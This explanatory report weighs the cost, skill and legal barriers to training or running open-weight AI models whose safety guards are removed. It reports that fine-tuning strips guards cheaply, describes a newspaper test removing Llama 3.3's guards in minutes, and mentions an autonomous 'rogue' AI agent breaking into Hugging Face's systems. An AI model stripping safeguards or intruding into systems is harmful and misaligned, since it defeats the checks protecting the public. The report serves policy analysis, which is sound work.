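# Barriers to training and running open-weight AI models without safety guards: cost, know-how and law

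## What is an open-weight model, and what are its safety guards?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine what it does. Anyone can then download the model, copy it, change it and run it on their own machines. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. The flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that the weights stay on servers the company controls and users send requests to the models over the internet.

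Developers of both sorts usually add safety guards, meaning anything that stops a model from producing harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon. With an open-weight model, the user has the whole model and can remove the guards. High cost and scarce know-how would limit who could obtain an unguarded model (one that never had guards or has lost them). If neither barrier exists, preventing harm depends more on law.

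### From pretraining to safety training

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. What the model learns about chemistry or French is stored in the weights rather than written in by a programmer, so anyone who has the weights and a program to run them has a working copy of the model.

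The first stage, pretraining, is the most expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. If a user types in a question, a base model may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

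Developers then train the base model further, partly to make it answer helpfully and partly to make it refuse harmful requests. The second part is called safety training. People write examples of good refusals or rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to give the kinds of answers they approved. These are the same weights that pretraining set, so safety training doesn't add a separate component to the model.

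Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a university on a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, deliberately or by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users could weaken a model's guards without meaning to, and standard tests often missed the change.

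People often call these models "open source", mostly wrongly. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reserves that term for models whose developers also disclose the training code and information about the training data. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the data and code, but they can change it with the weights alone. Licence terms are a weak obstacle to prohibited uses. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military projects allegedly used them, according to Özcan and colleagues.

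### Guards in the weights and guards around the model

Some guards are built into a model's weights. A developer can filter dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Or the developer can rely on safety training, which teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. Anyone who undoes the safety training gets that knowledge back at once, whereas someone with a filtered model first has to teach it what is missing.

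A company that hosts its own model can add more safeguards around it. Software can screen requests and answers, and staff can watch for odd patterns of use, limit volume, investigate abuse and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these measures, along with updating the guards and retiring the model, and points out that a download removes all of them for that copy. A filter is a separate program that runs beside the model, so the person who holds the weights need not run it.

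| Guard | Where it sits | What happens once the weights are out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data | In the weights | Every copy carries the gap; further training on the missing material can fill it |
| Safety training | In the weights | Every copy carries it until someone removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | Gone, unless the person running the copy installs one |
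| Monitoring, usage limits, account bans | Around the model | Gone; the developer cannot see who runs a copy or for what |
| Updates and withdrawal | Around the model | The developer can offer a new version, and users can ignore it |

Some developers offer replacements for the outer guards. OpenAI publishes two open-weight models that check text against a policy the user writes, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections of the company's hosted products. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such add-ons as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. It also describes removing the guards inside the weights as quick and cheap. Guards that survive deliberate modification are called tamper-resistant,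 and whether developers can build them is a separate question.

Users can sometimes remove a closed model's guards too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to strip a closed model's guards. With a hosted model, however, the company can detect what the customer is doing and cut off access.

### Why publication cannot be undone

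A model's weights are a file, and the developer cannot take that file back once people have downloaded it. OpenAI acknowledges that if attackers fine-tune its open-weight models for harm, it can neither add new protections nor revoke access. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Any product still using the old weights keeps the flaw.

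Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open-weight models, and the code-sharing site GitHub can both remove a model. Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. The UK AI Security Institute adds that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that releasing a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. Neither measure deletes the copies that people already have.

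10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose guards someone had deliberately removed, all published between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. These figures are approximate because they count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and because a language model sorted the repositories. The copies are held under separate accounts and on more than one site, so they remain available after the original is removed. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The online supply therefore depends partly on a few accounts, though losing them would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

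A developer's safety tests also lose some of their value when other people alter the model, because the tests cover only the published version. A good result is poor evidence that an altered version is safe, and Toh and Jain observe that no mechanism exists for testing altered versions before people use them.

### Why people want open weights, and models that refuse less

Developers still publish weights, and many of their customers want them to. In July 2026 a group of technology companies argued for open weights in an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reported about two dozen initial signatories, while IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) printed the full text with more than 70 names. IT-Online also named OpenAI among the companies lobbying for restrictions, although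 its list of signatories includes OpenAI.

Price is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. A business can run a small model for routine work and save the expensive hosted one for hard problems. CNA reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued publicly that models inside customers' own data centres will help control costs. Privacy is another reason, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines need not send patients' records to anyone. A supplier also cannot withdraw weights that a customer already holds, or raise their price. Researchers can study the inside of an open-weight model and look for flaws that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues stress the benefit to places that could never afford to train a leading model. They estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so choosing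 an open-weight model need not mean giving up much capability.

Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, computing or software to people who run open-weight models, so they stand to gain from wider use of these models. In the text on Microsoft's site, the signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

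There are also legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. Hugging Face had one in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent, which CNA describes as a rogue OpenAI model, broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, so they had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried hosted models, but the guards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own infrastructure and did in hours what they say would usually take days. The credentials that the attacker had touched never left the company's environment. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, emphasised that guards on American models had hampered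 the defence and that the staff had used a Chinese model instead.

Hugging Face does not report removing any guards from GLM-5.2, so the case shows that it needed a capable model under its own control, but not that the model had to be unguarded. Hugging Face also wrote that it was not arguing against guards on hosted models.

The purpose of other demand is less clear. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models without guards. General-purpose chatbots made up 37 per cent of them and cybersecurity tools 16 per cent. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest ambiguous. It classed none as plainly harmless, so the figures don't show how much of the use is legitimate.

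### Four ways to get an unguarded model

Someone who wants an unguarded model can train one from scratch and never add guards, but they have to pay for pretraining and find the data and specialists. Training a model that rivals the leading ones would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A weaker model costs less, and the size of this barrier depends on how much less.

Another way is to start from a base model that someone else has published. The developer has already paid for pretraining and has not yet taught the model to refuse, so there is little to remove. The model still has to be trained to follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues say this later stage of development takes a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labour. Any gaps in the model's knowledge left by filtering its pretraining data also remain.

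Someone can also modify a finished, guarded model, which keeps all the instruction-following that the developer paid for. A thief who obtained a closed model's weights could remove its guards in the same way, and the model would probably be more capable than any whose weights are public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

Finally, a user can download a copy that someone else has modified. The 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs count are copies of this kind, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had already noted numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Once one skilled person has modified a model, others can use the copy without knowing how to make the changes themselves, so a scarcity of know-how does not hold them back.

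These routes differ so much in cost and required skill that the claim "unguarded models are expensive" can be true for some but not others, so it has to be tested separately for each. Every route also includes the cost of running the model, which is higher for larger models.

### Where a law could act

A legislature that wants to restrict unguarded models can intervene at five points:

1. Training. The law can put duties on whoever trains a large model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so carries extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the computing effort.
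2. Release. The law can demand tests before a developer publishes weights, or forbid publication of some models.
3. Modification. The law can forbid people to remove guards, or make them answerable for what the altered model does.
4. Hosting and distribution. The law can require sites such as Hugging Face to refuse or take down unguarded models.
5. Possession or use. The law can punish a person for having such a model, or for what they do with it.

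These points differ in how many people a rule would have to reach. Few organisations can pretrain a leading model, so rules on training and first release would apply to few, but they would come too late for weights already in circulation. Rules on modification would have to reach many more people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published models without guards, 61 per cent of them only once. Rules on hosting would have to reach fewer, because most of the traffic that 10a Labs traced ran through two sites. Rules on possession and use would have to reach anyone with a suitable computer, and a model on a private machine sends no signal to its developer or the police.

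## What does it cost to train an unguarded model from scratch?

The claim that unguarded models are expensive looks strongest for someone who has to pay for pretraining. Computing makes up much of the cost, and the amount a training run needs can be estimated with a simple rule.

### From model size to dollars

The rule uses two numbers. One is the model's parameters, which here means the same as its weights. The other is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads as single units. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token: two when the network makes its prediction, and four when the program traces the error back and works out the corrections. Hence:

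training effort in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published unusually full figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule counts only the parameters used for each token, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

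In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert a training run's total FLOP to money. They divide the total by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly rent. They assume that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour and reaches only 15 to 35 per cent of its top speed in pretraining, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. On those assumptions, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 would take 1.7 million to 4 million chip-hours and cost $2.6 million to $12 million.

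DeepSeek reported that full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. It assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, so the reported figure is believable for a model of this size.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The figure covers one successful run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments on the model's design and data, and the figure doesn't include salaries. A less practised team would probably waste more, since DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. The figure is also based on a hypothetical rent of about $2,700 for each of the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster, far less than the price of buying one.

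Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models used 9.6 per cent of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The last two are Chinese developers of open-weight models. If DeepSeek spent in similar proportions, the computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range is rough because it rests on three companies whose budgets each cover several products. Staff add a lot more to the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff, including their company shares, at 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the leading models it examined, and energy at only 2 to 6 per cent.

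A newcomer can skip some experiments by copying what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Arcee AI, an American start-up, spent $20 million to produce four models in six months, according to a company statement quoted by the newsletter Interconnects. The total covers computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. The largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. VentureBeat reports that the $20 million was nearly half of all the money Arcee had raised.

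### Who can pay

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects training figures to help governments decide whether to build their own models. The table combines some of these figures with Arcee's and estimates for two newer DeepSeek models. The estimates use the model sizes and token counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and assume that DeepSeek paid the same amount per operation as for V3.

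| Model | Developer | Training effort by the rule | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.75 million | Reported computing |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Token count not published | About $4 million | 2.1 million chip-hours at $2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.6 million | Reported chip-hours at $2 |
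| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About $7 million | Estimated pretraining |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About $12 million | 6 million chip-hours at $2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | About $16 million | Estimated pretraining |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $20 million | The whole project, with smaller models |

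A government, a university consortium or a start-up with investors can find sums like these. Most individuals and small groups can't.

Smaller models are much cheaper to train. Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo and runs Interconnects, recalled that a one-billion-parameter version took about eleven days on 128 chips, or roughly $70,000 at $2 an hour per chip. According to *AI's Never Just One Thing*, some older small models that people still download in large numbers would cost at most a few thousand dollars to train today. Small models are far less capable than the models in the table, so they are a poor choice for someone who wants expert help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

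At the high end, the record cost of a training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only hardware and energy (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's database). Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Developers of leading open-weight models spend far less, but still more than they earn. Z.ai, for example, spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, while Fortune (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $106 million.

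However, the group that can pay for very large training runs is growing. The first model in Epoch AI's records to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### The know-how

Even a well-funded project needs skilled people. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on public models in Singapore and Switzerland, say experienced specialists are very scarce and warn that losing one lead engineer can delay a large project by months or years.

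Preparing the data is a big part of the work. A team has to gather trillions of tokens, clean them and find a mixture that teaches general reasoning without crowding out specialised knowledge. Arcee brought in a specialist company, DatologyAI, for this. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) credits 30 people from DatologyAI, 27 of them technical staff.

The team must then keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Meta's pretraining run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Lu and colleagues report that faults in the processors or their memory caused more than half of them. The software has to save its progress so that it can recover each time. Many of the best techniques are also secret or badly documented, so a new team has to find some of them by trial and error.

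Training after pretraining needs its own specialists. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from this stage. DeepSeek says it used a standard recipe for V4.1-Flash and put its effort into generating practice tasks and the environments in which the model attempts them. A newcomer with a published recipe therefore still needs people to build the tasks.

Arcee's experience shows that a capable team can learn all this fairly quickly. The company had plenty of experience modifying other developers' models, but had released its first pretrained model, a small one, only in July 2025. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing a design, mostly from published research and methods that other developers had used. It trained smaller models first to find problems cheaply. It also left out two techniques that DeepSeek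 had used, because too many new things at once would have made a failure hard to diagnose. Training the large model then took 33 days. However, Arcee's founders had years of related professional experience, so their success is weak evidence of what amateurs could manage.

### Why leaving out safety training saves little

Skipping safety training saves very little computing. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. After pretraining and a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, the rest of the training took 5,000 of those hours, about 0.2 per cent of the total, or $10,000. Safety training can have been only part of that.

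Developers now spend more on the later stages of training. MiniMax used about 258,000 chip-hours, costing $0.53 million, on one stage of training its M1 model, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. That stage improves the model's reasoning, so the developer of an unguarded model would want it too. Skipping safety work mainly saves the labour of preparing and testing refusals.

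Pretraining costs the same whether or not the developer intends to add guards, so its high price limits who can make a capable model, guarded or not. The price is a barrier only to people who start from scratch, because modifying a model that someone else has trained costs a tiny fraction as much.

### How fast the price falls

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls each year, even as the most expensive runs cost more. Developers find better designs and data, so later models need less training to do the same things. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth of the computing of Meta's Llama 3, the next-best open model at the time. It estimates that models of the same ability become about three times cheaper to develop each year.

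Other estimates differ widely:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale so that they could compare models of different years. Their estimates of the yearly gain were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.
- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from the MIT group FutureTech, found that the price of a given test score falls five to ten times a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall, and cheaper chips and competition for the rest. These are prices for running models, so they are only indirect evidence about training.
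- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at developers catching up with abilities that others had already reached. Between 2023 and 2025 the training computing they needed fell by 16 to 60 times a year.

Over two years, a threefold yearly fall would reduce the cost of a $5.6 million run to about $620,000, a sixteenfold fall to $22,000, and a sixtyfold fall to $1,500. The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things. The best-known threefold estimate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, whereas MIRI's covers later years and includes gains from training after pretraining. MIRI also fits its trend to the most efficient models of each period, whose scores may overstate their ability if their developers trained with the tests in mind. As late as October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*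 found that estimates of this kind differed by a factor of ten.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4-Pro, released earlier in 2026, in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the rule, the V4.1-Flash base model took less than half as much computing to train. One pair of models can't establish the yearly rate, but this one suggests that the computing needed for a given level of performance has kept falling. For a latecomer, a threefold fall each year seems a cautious assumption, and a sixtyfold fall an extreme one.

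### Training on another model's outputs

A latecomer can also send a large number of questions to a stronger model and train a new model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. This saves skilled labour as well as computing, because the stronger model generates examples that experts would otherwise have to write.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. This kind of training can be done with about 4 billion tokens, whereas pretraining takes trillions. But Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen models, so the experiment shows only how cheaply someone can improve an existing model.

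For a new model with a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that training on other models' outputs cuts the computing needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though its developers also made other improvements. Models trained this way tend to be worse at recalling facts, and good reasoning usually also requires a lot of practice by trial and error.

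A company that hosts a teacher model can try to stop others from training on its outputs. If it detects them, it can close their accounts or withhold its best models. Anthropic, for example, has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. The developer of an open-weight teacher has no such control once the weights are released.

### Do rules on chips get in the way?

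The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with the largest American developers, but haven't prevented them from training strong models. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which match the top speed of the better-known H100 but have slower memory and connections. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers can also smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. MiniMax rents all of its research computing, and Z.ai rents most of it.

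For a group outside China with a modest budget, the main problems are price and supply. Atkins said that Arcee fairly easily found 512 H100s, enough for its smaller models, but took quite a while to secure the 2,048 newer chips for Trinity Large. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the world's AI computing capacity was outside the five developers with the most resources. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months. Demand may be rising even faster, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so rents will not necessarily fall.

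Governments could require cloud companies to check their customers or report large training runs. A rule that began at 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would miss every model in the table that has an estimate, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close enough that computation the formula omits might put it over. A lower threshold would cover more runs, but cloud companies would still struggle to identify the unguarded ones, because safety training comes after pretraining and a customer can skip it.

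## What does it cost to remove the guards from a released model and run it?

Someone who starts from a released model doesn't pay for pretraining, only for removing the guards, if the model has any worth removing, and for a machine to run the result. In the tests that report a price, removal cost less than $200. Running costs rise with the size of the model, from the price of a cheap laptop for the smallest to more than $200 an hour for the largest.

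### What removal cost in tests

The first results came from models that are now obsolete. Toh and Jain report that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 of computing. Gade and colleagues did the same with the 13-billion-parameter version. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Qi and colleagues compromised a model's guards through OpenAI's commercial interface with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is closed, but Qi and colleagues got the same kind of result with Llama 2.

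Developers have since tried to train models to resist tampering. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote that dozens of examples and a few minutes were enough to undo such training. Gomes cites this as a finding about guards in general, but it concerns training meant to resist tampering. Ordinary safety training should be no harder to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives a similar figure, fewer than 100 examples, and cites six sources for it.

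In the best-known recent test, the Financial Times worked with the AI security company Alice to remove the guards from Meta's Llama 3.3. The newspaper reported in May 2026 that this took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of poison, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The journalists used free software that automates the work. Its maker told them that he had removed the guards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google didn't dispute that this can be done and called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

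The Financial Times doesn't report how often the altered model complied, whether its answers were correct, or what computer it ran on. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary laptop, so "no specialist hardware" may mean a powerful desktop. Even so, the barrier is very low when the work takes ten minutes on a machine that a newspaper can get access to.

### The largest models

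Published costs for removing the guards cover models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are far bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast.

The cost for a model of that size can only be estimated. The training would need very little computing because it involves so little text. A hundred one-page examples come to less than 100,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion. The main expense would be renting enough chips to hold the model. At the October 2026 prices given below, chips for Kimi K3 cost about $230 an hour, so a full day would cost about $5,500. Changing a model can take more memory than running it, which would raise the cost, and few people have experience with models spread across so many chips. However, only one person would have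 to succeed and publish the result.

People may not need to remove a model's guards to use it for cyberattacks. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 with its guards in place. CAISI (2026) reports that the guards did not stop the model from trying to write exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) or from attacking a simulated company network. The guards on two other large open-weight models were little more effective in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past those refusals without altering the model. None of these tests covered biological or chemical weapons, where the guards may be stronger.

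### Why safety training is easy to undo

Safety training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. It makes a refusal the most likely reply to certain requests, so undoing it only requires making an ordinary answer more likely again. A small amount of training is enough because the model doesn't need to learn new facts.

Training can weaken a model's guards by accident. Toh and Jain report that in Qi and colleagues' experiments, even harmless training examples weakened a model's refusals. Harmless examples contain no instructions for weapons, so any dangerous knowledge the model shows afterwards must already have been in the model.

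### Base models and ready-modified copies

With a published base model, the main cost is training it to follow instructions. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a computing cost of about €500,000 for training a model from scratch. The final stages, which turn a base model into a usable assistant, took about 4,000 of the 250,000 chip-hours, or roughly €8,000 at an assumed rent of €2 an hour. That is close to DeepSeek's $10,000 for V3.

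Starting from a base model therefore costs thousands of dollars in computing and requires a lot of skilled work, and the result will probably be less helpful than the developer's own finished model. When a finished model is available and its guards can be removed in minutes, few people have reason to choose the base model. It would become more attractive if developers found a way to make the guards in finished models hard to remove.

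The easiest option is to download a copy whose guards someone has already removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, counted more than 6,000 such copies on Hugging Face made with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Other counts differ because their scope differs. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of models with modified guards. The 10a Labs count of 3,471 leaves out compressed copies and stops in March 2026. The maker of the software in the Financial Times test claims that people have produced more than 3,500 models with it alone. That would be more than 10a Labs found across all techniques, so he may be including compressed copies or models that appeared after March.

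He also says that people have downloaded these models 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, although a few popular models probably account for most of the total. No independent count confirms this figure, and he has an interest in reporting a high one. The number of users could also be far smaller, because download counts include repeat and automated downloads.

Modified copies refuse unsafe requests less often. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of them with such requests, including ones for election disinformation or help with crimes. Unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests on average, and the modified copies complied substantially more often. A model that complies can still give a wrong or useless answer, so these results don't show how much the copies would help a criminal.

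Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing guards used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI company. Now, he said, anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can run an unguarded model. Schwartz sells protection against this kind of risk, so he has reason to stress how easy this is. But Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, made much the same point to the Financial Times, and the growing number of unguarded copies supports them.

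### Fine-tuning a closed model through its provider

Qi and colleagues' cheapest result involved a closed model. Gomes therefore argues that the problem is fine-tuning itself, which most commercial providers also offer, and that a law restricting only the distribution of weights would not address it.

Customers can remove the guards from some closed models too, but a customer who does this to a hosted model never receives the weights. They can't give copies to other people, or keep using the altered model if the provider closes the account. The provider can also inspect the training examples before accepting them. The $0.20 result was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how well providers protect their fine-tuning services today.

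### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in memory. The amount depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits (ones and zeros) the file uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. People then make compressed copies that round each parameter to about 4 bits, which loses some accuracy but cuts the memory needed by three quarters. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB at 16 bits and about 15 GB at 4 bits. A model with 1 trillion needs 2,000 GB at 16 bits and about 500 GB at 4 bits.

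The formula gives roughly the right size for Kimi K3. At 4 bits per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters should take up 1,400 GB, and Forkast gives the download as about 1,560 GB. The download is probably larger because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter.

The formula gives a minimum, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 use only some of their parameters for each token, but they still need enough memory for all of them, because the next token may use different ones. They do run faster than models of the same total size that use every parameter for each token.

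### What the machine costs

Data-centre chips are the usual choice for large models. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on safety filters published in October, values an hour on the 80 GB version of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, at $4. *EngGPT2* assumed €2 in March. The table uses the higher price and assumes that anyone who needs more than one chip rents them in servers of eight.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | Machine | Rent per hour |
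|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop | None needed |
| A mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | Home computer with a large graphics card, or one A100 | $4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 35 GB | One A100 | $4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Eight A100s | $32 |
| A very large model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight A100s | $32 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 24 A100s | $96 |

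Newer chips cost more and work faster. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used Nvidia's B200 and Amazon's cloud price for it, $14.21 per chip-hour. A B200 has about 180 GB of memory, so Kimi K3 would need at least nine. Two servers of eight chips each would cost $227 an hour.

These prices make occasional use affordable. Running a trillion-parameter model for four hours would cost $128, although running it day and night for a year would cost about $280,000. Renters also have to open an account and pay a cloud company, which leaves a record that using their own computer wouldn't.

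Buying a machine makes sense mainly for small models. A $400 laptop typically has 8 or 16 GB of memory. The operating system uses part of it, which leaves room for a model of roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters at 4 bits. Schwartz's claim about cheap laptops is true of small models but not of the leading ones. A home computer with a 24 GB graphics card can hold a 30-billion-parameter model. Some desktop computers have several hundred gigabytes of memory shared between the processor and graphics chip, and can hold much larger models but run them slowly. New eight-chip servers sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

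A mid-sized model costs little to run for one person asking questions. In *MAS-Guard*'s experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model and the programs that checked its work processed 1.4 billion tokens for about $4,600. About 150 million of those tokens were output, enough to fill more than a thousand novels. The researchers used two A100 GPUs for each copy of the model, possibly because they ran it without compression.

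Large models are cheapest to run when many customers share a machine. UK AISI compared prices for a 100-million-token attempt to break into a simulated network. At the developers' advertised rates, the attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Someone running a private, altered copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would pay more, because they would have to rent a whole server and pay for the time it stood idle.

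Running costs have also fallen quickly. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware became only about 30 per cent cheaper each year, enough to roughly halve the price over that period. Most of the rest must have come from other changes, such as better software and smaller models that perform as well as older large ones. People who already own a computer benefit too, because each new generation of small models does more on the same machine.

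### How far open-weight models lag behind

Cheap access to an unguarded model matters less if the model is far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI compares models with an index that combines the results of many tests. It found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

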